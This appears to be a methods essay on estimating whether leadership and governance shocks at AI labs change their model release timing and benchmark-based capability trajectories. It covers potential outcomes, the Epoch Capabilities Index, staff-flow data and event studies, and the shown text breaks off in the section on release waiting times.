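# Measuring whether governance shocks at AI labs change capability trajectories

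## The question and what a governance shock could change

AI labs, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models. A governance shock is a sudden change in who runs a lab or in how control over it works. For example, since 2023 one board has dismissed a chief executive and reinstated him within a week, senior researchers have left to start competitors, and companies have shut safety teams or merged research divisions. People who follow the industry tend to predict that the lab will fall behind after such a shock, or that it will ship faster because the people who would have objected are gone. These predictions are causal claims, so testing them means asking whether the lab's later models would have come out at a different time, or been of different quality, without the shock.

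Timing is easy to define, since a model has a release date. Quality needs a scale, and a convenient one is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which the research group Epoch AI builds from many benchmarks. A lab's capability trajectory is the best score its released models have reached, tracked over time. A finished model doesn't count until outsiders can use it, so a shock can change the trajectory without changing what the lab's researchers know how to build.

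### Kinds of shock

Most of the events fall under one of five headings:

- Dismissal of a leader: OpenAI's board removed Sam Altman on 17 November 2023, according to Fortune's *Why Sam Altman’s removal—and reinstatement—as OpenAI CEO actually matters* (2023).
- Voluntary exit: Mira Murati, OpenAI's chief technology officer, left in September 2024, by the account of Fletcher and Khan (2026), in *Pathways to AGI*.
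- Closure of a safety team: OpenAI disbanded its Mission Alignment team in February 2026, according to a personal blog, *OpenAI 2024-2025* (2026).
- Board or ownership fight: Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI, sued the company and Altman in 2024, as Fletcher and Khan record.
- Reorganisation imposed from above: Google merged its two research groups, Google Brain and DeepMind, in April 2023, again on the dating of Fletcher and Khan.

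The events don't fit neatly under these headings. Fletcher and Khan count Murati's exit among the slow results of Altman's dismissal ten months earlier, but the timing alone can't establish whether they are right. If they are, an analyst who treats her exit as a separate shock, or adjusts for it, will remove part of the dismissal's effect from the estimate. If she would have left anyway, counting her exit as part of that effect will make the dismissal look more damaging than it was.

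### The missing half of the comparison

Statisticians write the question down with what they call potential outcomes. Take one lab and one date, say a year after the shock. Let Y(1) stand for the best score the lab's models have reached by that date given the shock, and Y(0) for the best score they would have reached without it. The effect of the shock is

Y(1) − Y(0).

The same notation works for dates. If the lab's next model arrives fourteen months after the shock and would otherwise have arrived after twelve, the effect is a delay of two months. Because the lab went through the shock, we can observe only Y(1). Y(0), what the lab would have done without the shock, is a counterfactual and can never be observed. Imbens (2019), in *Potential Outcome and Directed Acyclic Graph Approaches to Causality*, follows Paul Holland in calling this the "fundamental problem of causal inference". Every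 method for studying governance shocks estimates Y(0), and the methods differ in what they base the estimate on.

A lab's capabilities before a governance shock are a poor estimate of what they would have been afterwards without it. Ding (2023) explains the problem in *A First Course in Causal Inference* using a headache. Suppose I took no aspirin yesterday and my headache stayed, then took one today and it went away. I may feel that I have seen both outcomes, but Ding treats the same person at two times as two units, each with one outcome observed and one missing. Today's headache might have gone away without the pill. Comparing the two days shows the aspirin's effect only if the untreated outcome would have been the same on both. That assumption is plainly false for AI labs, whose scores climb year after year, so a lab will almost always have better models a year after a shock than before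 it. Measuring the shock's effect therefore requires forecasting how much the models would have improved without it.

Why a shock hits one lab and not another also matters. Ding simulates 500 patients and a treatment that lowers their outcome by about 0.5 on average. When a coin flip decides who gets it, the treated patients' average outcome is 0.55 lower than the untreated patients', close to the true effect. When a doctor who knows how each patient will respond treats only those who will not be harmed, the treated patients' average is 2.17 higher. The treatment is the same in both runs, but the second comparison gives the wrong sign. A lab's prospects can similarly influence whether it has a governance shock. A parent company may reorganise a lab because its last model disappointed, or a chief scientist may leave because a rival's research looks more promising. In such cases, a simple comparison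 of shocked and unshocked labs will mix up the effect of the shock with the effect of the lab's existing prospects.

The notation also relies on two assumptions that are hard to satisfy at AI labs. The first is no interference, meaning that a shock at one lab does not affect outcomes at the others. Staff moving to rivals would be an obvious violation. The second is that the treatment is a single, well-defined thing. Ding gives body mass index as an example of an ill-defined treatment, because diet, exercise and surgery all lower it but may affect lifespan quite differently. "A change of chief executive" is also ill-defined, because it covers both a dismissal that lasts and one that the board reverses after five days. Y(0) is ambiguous as well. It could mean a November 2023 in which OpenAI's directors trusted Altman, or one in which they distrusted him and kept quiet. The second version still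 contains the quarrel, so the effect of the dismissal measured against it should be smaller, and two analysts who choose different versions can disagree without either having made a mistake.

### How a shock could reach the models

A governance shock can affect a lab's models only through something the lab uses to build or release them. The table lists the five most likely channels, with the expected direction and delay of each effect based on how labs operate. Nobody has measured these effects, so the directions and delays are expectations to test.

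| Channel | Expected effect | Expected delay |
|---|---|---|
| Lost staff and know-how | Later releases, lower scores | Six months to two years |
| Management attention | Later releases | Weeks to a few months, then fading |
| Funding and compute | Either way, depending on whether investors retreat or commit | Four months to two years |
| Release rules | Earlier releases if the lab loosens them, later if it tightens them | Almost none |
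| Research direction | Either way | A year or more |

Staff losses affect a lab's capabilities slowly because people leave gradually. A week after Altman's dismissal, when he had already been reinstated, Hetzner (2023) reported that OpenAI's staff were reassessing the company's future, which does not mean they were resigning. A lab also already has most of the people it needs for a model in training. The loss also depends on who leaves. Fletcher and Khan point out that the founders of Thinking Machines Lab, Murati's new company, included those who had led post-training for OpenAI's GPT-4o model (the tuning that turns a raw model into a usable product). Such practical knowledge is hard to write down for a successor, but a lab can regain it if people return, as three of the group did together in January 2026.

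A governance shock could slow capability work by diverting management's attention. The argument for this is mostly common sense, since executives who spend a month dealing with lawyers and reporters have less time for training runs. Any effect is probably short, and it might not show in the public record of a lab that releases a major model every several months.

Funding can change within days. On the Monday after the dismissal, Fortune (2023) called a planned sale of employees' shares, at a valuation of $86 billion, "effectively dead on arrival". Computing power normally takes longer to change because data centres have to be built, but Fletcher and Khan note that xAI took a cluster of 100,000 chips from concept to operation in 122 days, which is the basis for the four months in the table. A change of control can also bring in money. In 2019, OpenAI created a for-profit subsidiary that capped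 investors' returns, and Microsoft invested its first $1 billion the same year.

Release rules may be the strongest channel, and they are the one people most often overlook. Google had a working conversational model, LaMDA, in 2021 but held it back over worries about safety and reputation. By Fletcher and Khan's estimate, OpenAI released ChatGPT about eighteen months later. They judge in hindsight that LaMDA was ready for the public, and it may not have been. Still, the case suggests that such a rule can delay a release by more than a year without changing the underlying research. Loosening a rule can also bring a release forward. xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a safety report and published one a month later, so the report did not delay the launch.

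Research direction is the slowest and least predictable channel. Fletcher and Khan believe that neither Google Brain nor DeepMind could have built the Gemini models alone, and they credit the merger. This claim about Y(0) may well be true, but they don't estimate what the two groups would have released separately.

### When the channels cancel

These channels can have opposite effects, so the total effect of a shock can be small even when its parts are large. Suppose a lab loses safety staff who would have spent two months testing the next model, and also loses researchers whose absence delays development by two months. The model still comes out on its original date. An analyst with perfect knowledge of Y(0) would correctly report no effect on timing, even though the public gets a less tested model from a weaker lab.

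These effects also appear at different times. Skipping tests speeds up the next release, which is nearly finished, while losing researchers slows the one after it. A nine-month study would therefore find that the shock accelerated the lab, while a two-year study may find the reverse. It would be better to choose the study window before seeing the data.

Economists and epidemiologists use mediation analysis to estimate the effect through each channel separately. Imbens warns that this takes more assumptions than estimating the total effect, because the analyst has to establish the effect of the shock on each intermediate step and then the effect of each step on the outcome. That isn't feasible for a single lab with a few releases, but public data might conceivably reveal the total effect. Imbens also quotes the statistician Andrew Gelman's remark that anything that could plausibly have an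 effect will not have an effect of exactly zero. On that view, it is worth estimating the size of a governance shock's effect, but not worth much effort to test whether there was one at all.

### One lab, its rank, and the frontier

Whether a shock slowed the lab down is a different question from whether it "set AI back" or "handed the lead to a rival". The frontier is the highest ECI score that any released model has reached by a given date. Because it is a maximum, a slowdown at one lab directly affects it only if that lab would otherwise have set the highest score.

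As an invented example, suppose lab A is on course to reach a certain score in June and lab B in July. A shock then delays A by four months, to October. A ranks second instead of first between July and October, but the frontier reaches the score only one month late, because B gets there in July. Now suppose some of A's researchers move to B and speed it up by a month. B reaches the score in June, so the frontier is not delayed at all. Anyone who used B as A's counterfactual would estimate an effect of five months instead of the true four, because A went from one month ahead of B to four months behind. If A had been well behind the leaders from the start, its delay would not have affected the frontier in either case.

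The best evidence on how much of a lab's loss is gained elsewhere comes from universities. *Faculty mobility reallocates research capacity within persistent institutional hierarchies* (2026) compares professors who changed institution with peers who had not moved. The movers' output was already rising before they left, and afterwards it was about 1.2 to 1.8 publications a year above the baseline. After adjustment for existing trends, the effect of the move itself on productivity was close to zero. The professors remained as productive after moving, so their new universities gained roughly what their old ones lost. I expect the transfer to be less complete between AI labs, because researchers who leave lose access to the lab's computing cluster and private code.

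Staff do move between labs. During the November 2023 crisis, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said that any OpenAI employee who wanted to leave would be welcome at Microsoft, and Fortune (2023) reported that other companies were publicly trying to recruit them. The founding of Anthropic in early 2021 by a group of senior OpenAI researchers may have slowed OpenAI while advancing the frontier, which would make it perhaps the clearest case of the three questions having different answers. Fletcher and Khan argue that it cost OpenAI some of its most experienced people and also sped up the race by adding a strong competitor.

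### What researchers have measured so far

As of December 2026, there appears to be no published estimate of the effect of a governance shock on any AI lab's capabilities. Most related studies concern share prices.

Chou, Chen and He, in *OpenAI's technological announcements*, found that shares in Taiwanese AI firms outperformed those of matched firms around OpenAI's product news. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) applies a similar method to US Treasury yields and technology shares around model releases, but its results for the shares are imprecise. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) covers two Chinese models and warns that its figures are not causal estimates, partly because other news broke on the same days. These results do not directly apply to governance shocks, because all three papers study the effects of model releases, which are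 the outcome here.

OpenAI had no listed shares in November 2023, so there was no share price to register Sam Altman's dismissal. The closest substitute is Fortune's calculation that Microsoft's market value rose by $63 billion, or a little over 2 per cent, between the Friday close and midday on Monday. That figure is not adjusted for movements in the rest of the market. At best it reflects what traders thought Microsoft stood to gain, which is relevant to rank among rivals but hardly at all to when OpenAI's next model would appear.

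*Understanding Interfirm AI Talent Flow Networks through Online Professional Profiles* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) comes closer in method. It uses about 535 million employment records to map which listed firms hired AI workers from which others between 2010 and 2022. It then compares firms that suddenly became more central in this network with similar firms that did not. Across 136 such events, enterprise value (roughly, what it would cost to buy the whole firm, debts included) was about 10 per cent higher than at the matched firms, with a standard error of about 5 points. Evidence of higher earnings was much weaker. The paper acknowledges that good prospects could have attracted both the workers and the investors. Even averaged over 136 events, the result only just clears the usual bar for statistical significance, so it would be hard to learn much from a single dismissal.

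*Pathways to AGI* is the closest work on this subject. Fletcher and Khan treat exits, mergers and the November 2023 crisis as turning points. They also suggest that OpenAI might be nearer to general intelligence today if it had protected its Superalignment team, which was set up to work out how to control far more capable systems. They build no comparison that could show this to be wrong. Their dates are also sometimes loose. For example, they place the departure of Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, in June 2024, although he announced it in mid-May. An error of a few weeks matters little in a narrative, but it could undermine an estimate of whether a model came two months late.

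## Measuring releases, staffing and benchmark progress

Testing for a shock's effect requires dated observations of each lab from well before the shock to well after it. Outsiders already collect such observations on benchmark scores, release dates and staff, though mostly for other purposes. All three kinds of data contain errors that an analyst could mistake for a shock's effect.

### Putting many benchmarks on one scale

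A single benchmark can't follow a lab for several years, because early models get almost everything wrong and later ones get almost everything right. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe how the ECI gets around this. Each model has one number for its ability, and each benchmark has a difficulty and a slope. The predicted score is

score = σ(slope × (ability − difficulty)),

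where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) is an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1. A model whose ability equals the difficulty scores 50 per cent, and the slope sets how quickly scores rise around that point. Suppose a benchmark has a difficulty of 140 and a slope of 0.2. Models with abilities of 130, 140, 150 and 160 would score about 12, 50, 88 and 98 per cent. The last ten points of ability hardly move the score, so by then a harder benchmark has to do the measuring.

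A fitting program searches for the abilities, difficulties and slopes that together best reproduce all the scores. Scores from models tested on both an old and a new benchmark link the two. Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. The scores determine only relative positions, since adding the same number to every ability and difficulty leaves the predictions unchanged. Epoch AI can therefore choose the units, and it sets Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) at 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 (August 2025) at 150. A score of 140 means only that a model is halfway between those two on this scale.

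Epoch AI scores a model only if it has at least four benchmark results, so a lab's strongest product can go unscored. Grok 4 Heavy and Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, which use extra computing on each answer, both appear without a score in Epoch's table from mid-2026. Epoch publishes a 90 per cent interval for nearly every model it scores. Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, for instance, scores 133.0, with an interval from 128.5 to 135.0. Intervals this wide limit what a study of one lab could detect.

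New results also change old scores, because all the scores are estimated jointly. Between the mid-2026 table and Epoch AI's data of 1 September 2026, xAI's Grok 4.20 fell from 154.3 to 152.1, a drop equal to almost two months of progress at the frontier's recent pace. The leader changed too, with GPT-5.5 Pro 0.3 points ahead of Claude Fable 5 in the earlier table and 0.8 behind it in the later one. An analyst who copied some scores in June and others in September could find an effect that came entirely from the re-estimation. Taking every score from one dated copy of the data is safer, and the scores below come from the September copy unless otherwise stated.

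Labs also report many of the underlying results themselves. Independent checks follow weeks to months after release, according to *The Growing Pains of Frontier Models* (Amin, 2026). Epoch reduces the risk of cherry-picking by running its own tests and using independent leaderboards. But it can't fully correct for labs that train towards popular benchmarks, and it sees some evidence that developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download, do this more aggressively. If so, the index overstates the capabilities of Meta's open-weight Llama models.

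A single number also doesn't show which abilities a lab is building. Ho and colleagues found that Anthropic's Claude models did better than predicted on a software-engineering benchmark and worse on one that involves images, while Google's Gemini models tended to do the reverse. Amin reports that DeepSeek, a Chinese lab, moved 15.9 percentage points from reasoning towards coding over four releases, relative to a trend across ten labs. Models typically fall about 8 points from that trend, so this is only suggestive evidence of a shift. A new research chief who redirects a lab towards coding could still change its ECI without making its models better or worse overall, depending on which benchmarks Epoch includes.

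### How fast the frontier moves

Epoch AI's September 2026 analysis estimates that the frontier advances 6 points a year for non-reasoning models and 14 for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The first estimate is based on ten models that set a record among non-reasoning models, from GPT-4 in March 2023 to GPT-4.5 in February 2025. The second is based on thirteen, from OpenAI's o1-mini in September 2024 to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. These are the latest estimates available, and they exclude models released since 1 September. Ho and colleagues had earlier estimated 0.55 of their raw units a year for the whole frontier, or about 13 points.

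The slopes depend on where the analyst divides the data. Epoch AI previously extended the series back to December 2021 and placed a single break in April 2024, which gave slopes of about 8 points a year before the break and 15 after. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) then compared eight curve shapes by how well each predicted the performance of later models. Separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models did best on three of the four measures, including the ECI, but several smoothly accelerating curves did nearly as well.

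The fourth measure, based on WeirdML V2, showed no acceleration. This benchmark gives a model five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Epoch suggests that labs have not trained for such restricted conditions, and warns that it had only about a year of earlier data. The other three measures rely heavily on mathematics and programming, where a computer can check answers and training is easier. The figure of 14 points a year is probably too high as a measure of general progress.

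### One lag, two answers

A model's score can be expressed as a lag in months behind the frontier, which is easier to interpret than a gap in index points. Llama 4 Maverick came out in early April 2025 with a score of 133.0. The frontier first passed that score on 12 September 2024, when OpenAI released o1-mini at 136.6, so Maverick was about 7 months behind. Lag can also be measured against the trend line for reasoning models, which stood at about 145.3 in early April 2025. Maverick was 12.3 points below that line, and dividing this gap by the line's slope of 14 points a year gives a lag of a little over 10 months.

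The answers differ because the frontier jumped in September 2024, when the first reasoning models arrived. The second method compares Maverick with a frontier that did not exist. Extended backwards, the reasoning line reaches 133.0 in late May 2024, but no lab had released a reasoning model by then and the best public model, GPT-4o, scored 128.8. The result also depends on which line the analyst chooses. The non-reasoning line crossed 133.0 in early October 2024, which would make Maverick only 6 months behind. By mid-August 2026, the reasoning line had risen to 164.5 while the best released model scored 162.5, so this method would put every lab behind, including the leader.

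From here on, lag has the first meaning, the time from when the frontier first reached a score to when the lab released its newest model with that score. This measure doesn't require a trend line and includes only models that people could use. A lab's lag grows by one month every month until it releases a better model.

This definition has weaknesses too, because the frontier moves in steps. A model scoring 130.1 and one scoring 136.6 would have the same lag if they came out on the same day. A small error in the score usually doesn't change the lag, but a slightly larger one can change it by months. Maverick would still be 7 months behind at the top of its interval, but nearly 11 months behind at the bottom.

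Lag is also less informative for labs that set records, because their lag is zero however far ahead they are. A shock that shortened such a lab's lead would not show up in its lag, but could show up in how long the lead lasted. Epoch AI found that GPT-4 led for 352 days and that no model since has led for as many as 100, with a median of about seven weeks. OpenAI released ten of the thirteen record-setting reasoning models, so comparing it with the frontier largely means comparing it with itself. A shock that slowed OpenAI would probably have slowed the frontier too, so OpenAI's lag would understate the slowdown.

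### What METR's time horizon adds

METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures capability by the length of the tasks a model can complete, in terms of the time a person would need. For each model it fits a curve relating task length to the chance of success. The 50 per cent time horizon, h, is the length at which the predicted chance is one half. For any other chance p, the horizon is h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β), where β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If β is 1, a model with a 50 per cent horizon of four hours has an 80 per cent horizon of one hour. Time horizons are easier to interpret than ECI points and provide a partly independent check on them. Ho and colleagues predicted the logarithm of the horizon from their ability scores with an R² of 0.85, and when the ECI launched, Epoch AI estimated that 5 points corresponded to roughly one doubling of the horizon.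 At 14 points a year, that would mean a doubling about every four months. But METR covers fewer models, and its tasks come from research and software engineering. It also revised its figures in March 2026 after finding an unintended penalty term in the fit. METR acknowledges that the newest models fail relatively few of its tasks, so the estimates are least certain for frontier models.

### What counts as a release

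Epoch's September data contain eleven models that OpenAI released between January and August 2026. They came out on six different days, and only three beat OpenAI's previous best score. Counting models, release days or new best scores is defensible, but the three counts lead to different conclusions about speed. The count of new best scores includes nothing between GPT-5.5 Pro in April and the end of August, although OpenAI released the three GPT-5.6 models in July. The best of those scored 161.1 against GPT-5.5 Pro's 161.7, a difference well inside the uncertainty intervals.

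It is therefore better to keep separate series for release timing and capability. In the timing series, a release is a new flagship model with its own name or number, counted once. Smaller versions and updates under an old name don't count. Every scored model is eligible for the capability series, which rises only when a model beats the lab's previous best. For example, the March, May and June 2025 versions of Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 144.6, 143.0 and 145.8. They count as one release in the timing series. The capability series rises in March and June but doesn't fall in May, because the lab had already reached a higher score in March.

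A lab can also make its trajectory rise faster by releasing more often. Suppose its research improves steadily by 14 points a year. If it releases its best model once a year, its public model will be 7 points behind its research on average. With monthly releases, the average gap is about 0.6 points. A new chief executive who switched the lab from annual to monthly releases would raise its average public score by more than 6 points without any change in the research.

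*Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* partly removes this effect by drawing a straight line between one record and the next instead of holding the score flat. This is sensible for a long-run trend, but it creates a problem for studying a shock, because the line between the last release before the shock and the first one after it depends on both. A disappointing model released in June would lower the estimated scores for March. An analyst who plans to split a series at the date of a shock should hold each score flat until the next release.

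### Which date, and who chose it

A single model can have several dates. Epoch AI's September table lists "GPT-4 Turbo (Nov 2023)" under 25 January 2024, although OpenAI showed the model on 6 November 2023, probably because Epoch AI's raw table puts a November preview and a January preview under the same name. This 80-day gap matters more than it normally would because Altman's dismissal on 17 November 2023 falls between the two dates. The earlier date makes GPT-4 Turbo OpenAI's last major release before the crisis, while the later one makes it a quick release ten weeks afterward, which might look like evidence that the crisis did no harm.

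The same raw table has separate columns for the date a model became public knowledge and the date the scored version came out. OpenAI announced o3 on 20 December 2024 and released it almost four months later, on 16 April 2025. For xAI's Grok 3, the two dates are 17 February and 9 April 2025. The frontier passed Grok 3's score in mid-December 2024, so Grok 3's lag is two months measured to the first date and nearly four measured to the second.

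The most useful release date is the first day people outside the lab could use the model, in an app or through an API. By this rule, GPT-4 Turbo was released in November 2023 and o3 in April 2025. Grok 3's date would be February 2025 if xAI's subscribers had access by then. A demonstration doesn't count, since a lab can give one long before the product works reliably.

Labs choose their release dates, and technical readiness is only one consideration. A lab with a finished model can hold it back for more testing, wait until it has enough chips to serve customers, or rush it out to draw attention away from a rival's launch. OpenAI released GPT-5.3 Codex and Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 on the same day, 5 February 2026. That could be a coincidence, given how many models are released each year, but labs have obvious reasons to watch each other. A lab in a governance crisis also has a reason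 to release something quickly, to reassure its investors and staff. A quick release after a shock is therefore weak evidence that research continued undisturbed.

### Models the public hasn't seen

Labs have better models in-house than the ones they sell, so the capability trajectory trails the research by an unknown and changing interval. The delay between the announcement and release of o3 suggests that this interval can reach four months, or more if the model existed well before OpenAI announced it. At 14 points a year, four months corresponds to almost 5 points.

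A constant interval would do little harm, because it would shift the whole series without changing its shape. But a shock can change the interval by changing the lab's release rules. If new managers lengthen pre-release testing from three months to five, the public score at any given time will be about 2.3 points lower than it would have been.

Outside evaluators occasionally see more than the public does. According to Globaia, a website that summarised METR's November 2026 assessment of Anthropic, METR and the company both used Anthropic's own version of the ECI. METR's trend was higher, mainly because it included newer, unreleased models. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers. Public data can therefore confirm that unreleased models affect the trend, but outsiders still can't adjust a lab's record for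 them or compare their effect before and after a shock.

### Counting staff

Data firms estimate staff numbers mostly by reconstructing who worked where from public sources such as professional profiles. SignalFire (2025), a venture capital firm, tracks more than 650 million people this way, and Fortune (2025) reported its figures for how many of the people hired over the previous two years each lab had kept. The closest equivalent for 2026 is an analysis by the British firm Zeki Data, which compares arrivals with departures among 20,900 researchers and engineers at ten companies. *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) reports that analysis.

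| Lab | Recent hires retained, 2025, from Fortune | Arrivals per departure, from Nolan |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | 22 (2025) |
| Google DeepMind | 78% | About 2 (third quarter of 2026) |
| OpenAI | 67% | 5.7 (2025) |
| Meta | 64% | 3 (2025) |

The two columns measure different things. If a lab loses 50 people a year and cuts annual hiring from 600 to 100, it goes from 12 arrivals per departure to 2, although its staff are no more likely to leave. DeepMind's ratio fell from about 12 to about 2 between the second quarter of 2023 and the third quarter of 2026, which may reflect more departures, less hiring or both. The first ratio may also be unusually high, because DeepMind merged with Google Brain that quarter and Zeki may have counted the Brain staff as arrivals.

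Meta's ranking depended heavily on the measure. It came last in the May 2025 retention figures, but three months later Semafor's *Meta has best hiring, retention rates among Big Tech, study shows* (2025) reported that SignalFire had rated the company "Best in Show" because two engineers had joined for each one who left. Semafor also noted that the younger labs' short histories make their retention hard to assess. In a lab that doubles in size every year, most employees haven't been there long enough to leave.

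Flows between particular labs show where interference is most likely. Fortune reported that engineers were eight times as likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic as to go the other way, and for DeepMind the ratio was nearly eleven to one. By August 2026, according to Nolan, 25 per cent of those who had left DeepMind in the past year had gone to Anthropic, 21 per cent to Meta and 14 per cent to OpenAI. The 2025 ratios could mislead if they compare numbers of people instead of rates. If a lab of 4,000 and a lab of 500 each lose 1 per cent of their staff to the other, 40 people move one way and 5 the other, which is also eight to one. The direction is probably right, given Anthropic's high retention, but the ratios may exaggerate how much more attractive Anthropic was.

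The most serious gap for studying governance shocks is in who the datasets cover. Zeki leaves out managers and executives, so the departure of a chief scientist or founder may not appear. Zeki also warns that it may undercount because it relies on public information. SignalFire (2026) leaves Meta's AI division out of its comparison of labs because LinkedIn doesn't list the division separately from the rest of the company. People also often update their profiles months after changing jobs, or never, which makes the timing of any wave of exits less certain.

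Author lists avoid some of these problems because they name the people who built a particular system, and anyone can check where those people work now. Johnivan (2025), in *Will Meta’s Retention Issues Put Its Llama AI in Jeopardy?*, reported that 11 of the 14 people listed on Meta's first Llama paper had left by May 2025, 27 months after it appeared. Nolan reports that 13 of the 29 authors listed for AlphaFold2, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, had left by August 2026. At the rates in the retention column, five or six of the Llama authors would have left by then, and 13 or 14 of the AlphaFold2 authors would have left in the five years since their paper came out in 2021. By this rough standard, Meta lost about twice as many authors as expected, while DeepMind's loss was ordinary. However, the rates describe recent hires, and people who write famous papers get more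 job offers than most, so the Llama team's visibility may explain some of Meta's excess.

Author lists have become less useful for tracking a whole lab. Language Log's *AI Hyperauthorship* (2024) counts 533 names on Meta's Llama 3 paper, 222 of them core contributors who worked on the model for at least two-thirds of the project. The significance of losing 11 people from such a list would depend on which 11 left. Labs also publish less. Nolan recounts that DeepMind introduced stricter internal review and a six-month embargo on some strategically sensitive papers, which Zeki thinks may have made the lab less attractive to researchers. Such a policy can increase departures and make them harder to trace through papers.

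## Comparing a lab with its own past: event studies

The simplest guess is that, without a shock, a lab would have carried on as before. An event study turns this guess into a prediction, using data from before a dated event, and compares the prediction with what followed. The method comes from finance, where the usual reference is MacKinlay's "Event Studies in Economics and Finance" (1997).

### The procedure

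Shares are the easiest case, because they have a price on every trading day. The analyst works through six steps:

1. Fix the event date. For Ekkayokkaya (2023), in *Event study methods in corporate governance studies*, this is the day the market first learns of the event, which can be months before a new chief executive starts work.
2. Choose an estimation window, a stretch of earlier data that shows how the share normally moves. *The Price of Permission* (2026), which studies firms that newly qualified under two index providers' rules, uses the trading days from 250 to 30 before the event.
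3. Fit a prediction within that window. The usual one is a + b × the market's return, where a is the share's average drift and b is how strongly it moves with the market.
4. Subtract the prediction from what happened on and around the event date.
5. Add up the gaps.
6. Test whether the total is larger than ordinary noise would produce.

The gap for a single day is

abnormal return = actual return − (a + b × market return).

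Suppose a is 0 and b is 1.2. If the market rises by 0.5 per cent while the share falls by 1 per cent, the predicted return is +0.6 per cent and the abnormal return is −1.6 per cent. For the test, let σ be the standard deviation of the abnormal returns in the estimation window. If each day's noise is independent, the total abnormal return over L days has a standard deviation of σ√L, and about one total in twenty will be more than 1.96σ√L from zero by chance. With a σ of 1.2 per cent, that threshold is 2.4 per cent for one day and 4.1 per cent for three. A longer window can capture a slow reaction but also raises the threshold. Ekkayokkaya advises making the window as short as possible.

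### Evidence from share prices

OpenAI is unlisted, so an event study has to use the share price of Microsoft, its largest investor. Robison (2023), in *Sam Altman is out as OpenAI CEO*, reported that Microsoft fell 1.7 per cent on the day of the dismissal, a loss of nearly $47 billion. That fall is too small to meet the one-day threshold in the example above, so it is weak evidence about OpenAI's future.

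The result also depends on where the window ends. *Satya Nadella added $63 billion in market value for Microsoft* (Jones, 2023) reports that the shares dropped from $373 to $367 within minutes of the announcement and reached $378 by midday on Monday. The $63 billion gain since Friday's close, spread over 7.429 billion shares, implies a close of about $369.50. Measured from $373, Microsoft was down 1.6 per cent within minutes, down 0.9 per cent at Friday's close and up 1.3 per cent by midday on Monday. If Robison's 1.7 per cent covers the whole of Friday, as such figures usually do, the shares had closed at about $376 on Thursday, and nearly half of Friday's fall came before the news was public.

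Monday's price also reflects a second event. Around midnight on Sunday, Nadella announced that Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, would lead a new research lab inside Microsoft. Investors were then pricing in the possibility that Microsoft would get much of OpenAI's talent without buying the company. That move could have raised Microsoft's share price while badly setting back OpenAI's next model.

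The basic limitation of share prices here is that they move when investors change their expectations of a firm's future profits, whether or not the quality of anyone's models changes. The same announcement can raise one firm's share price and lower another's. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Is Fast Becoming a Whale in Stock Market It Has Shunned* (2025) describes Shopify and Etsy shares soaring after OpenAI added instant purchases to ChatGPT, while a blog post about OpenAI's internal tools unsettled investors in software firms such as Atlassian. *AI Agents in Financial Markets* (2026) found a similar pattern around news about AI agents on 24 February 2026, when prices fell most at the firms whose revenue was most exposed. Trading volume roughly doubled both at those firms and in the comparison group, so something else may have been moving the market that day.

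*Do OpenAI's Activities Affect Big Tech?* (Terada, 2025) uses short event studies to estimate how OpenAI's activities affected the shares of Alphabet, Apple, Meta, Amazon and Microsoft. The events were product launches, investments and integrations with other firms' products, and the abstract does not mention Altman's dismissal. ChatGPT's release had no statistically significant effect on any of the five. The market response to Microsoft's investments in OpenAI was neutral, but Microsoft's shares rose when it added OpenAI's technology to Bing and Edge, and Apple's rose when it did the same with iOS. If share prices hardly moved when ChatGPT launched, a flat price after a governance shock would be weak evidence that the lab's research was unharmed.

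Microsoft's size is also a problem, because OpenAI's $86 billion valuation was about 3 per cent of Microsoft's market value. Even if Microsoft had owned all of OpenAI and lost it overnight, the direct loss would barely have exceeded the one-day detection threshold. A two-month delay to one model would be too small to detect. The textbook chapter *Event Studies* points out that an abnormal return only describes how a price moved against a benchmark. Treating it as the effect of the event requires further assumptions, including that nothing else relevant happened in the window.

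### Changes in level and slope

The same steps work on a lab's scores. There is no market return to subtract, so the simplest prediction is the lab's own trend. Statisticians call the result an interrupted time series. In the form used by *Effect estimates can be accurately calculated with data digitally extracted*, a methods paper from medical research, the equation is

score = β₀ + β₁t + β₂D + β₃(t − T)D + error,

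where t is time, T is the date of the shock, and D is 0 before the shock and 1 after it. The slope before the shock is β₁. The immediate jump or drop is β₂, and the change in slope is β₃. Suppose a lab was gaining 14 points a year, and a shock costs it 2 points at once and slows it to 10 points a year. Then β₂ is −2 and β₃ is −4, and after a year the lab is 6 points below where it would have been.

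Estimating the changes in level and slope separately helps show how a shock affected the lab. A new rule that holds back finished models should lower the level without changing the slope. A loss of researchers should mostly reduce the slope, which a study that tests only for a sudden drop would miss.

*The performance of interrupted time series designs*, a study of learning losses during school closures, gives a minimum of two measurements on each side of the interruption. That is enough to fit a line to each side, but four coefficients always fit four points exactly, so the error can't be estimated.

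It's tempting to get around the shortage by using the lab's best score on every day of the year. But the score stays flat between releases, so each day's error is nearly a copy of the previous day's. The usual model for this is

error today = ρ × error yesterday + new noise,

where ρ is the correlation between neighbouring days. For estimating an average, n such observations are worth roughly n(1 − ρ)/(1 + ρ) independent ones. With a ρ of 0.99, 365 daily scores are worth about two. A program that ignores this will report a tiny standard error and find an effect of almost any shock. The remedy is to use one observation per release, or at least to model the correlation, and accept that the answer will be vague.

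### Release dates as waiting times

Release dates need a different model, because most days have no release. The simplest one assumes that a lab releases at a constant average rate λ and that the chance of a release tomorrow doesn't depend on how long it has been since the last one. The probability of a silence longer than t is then

P(wait > t) = e^(−λt).

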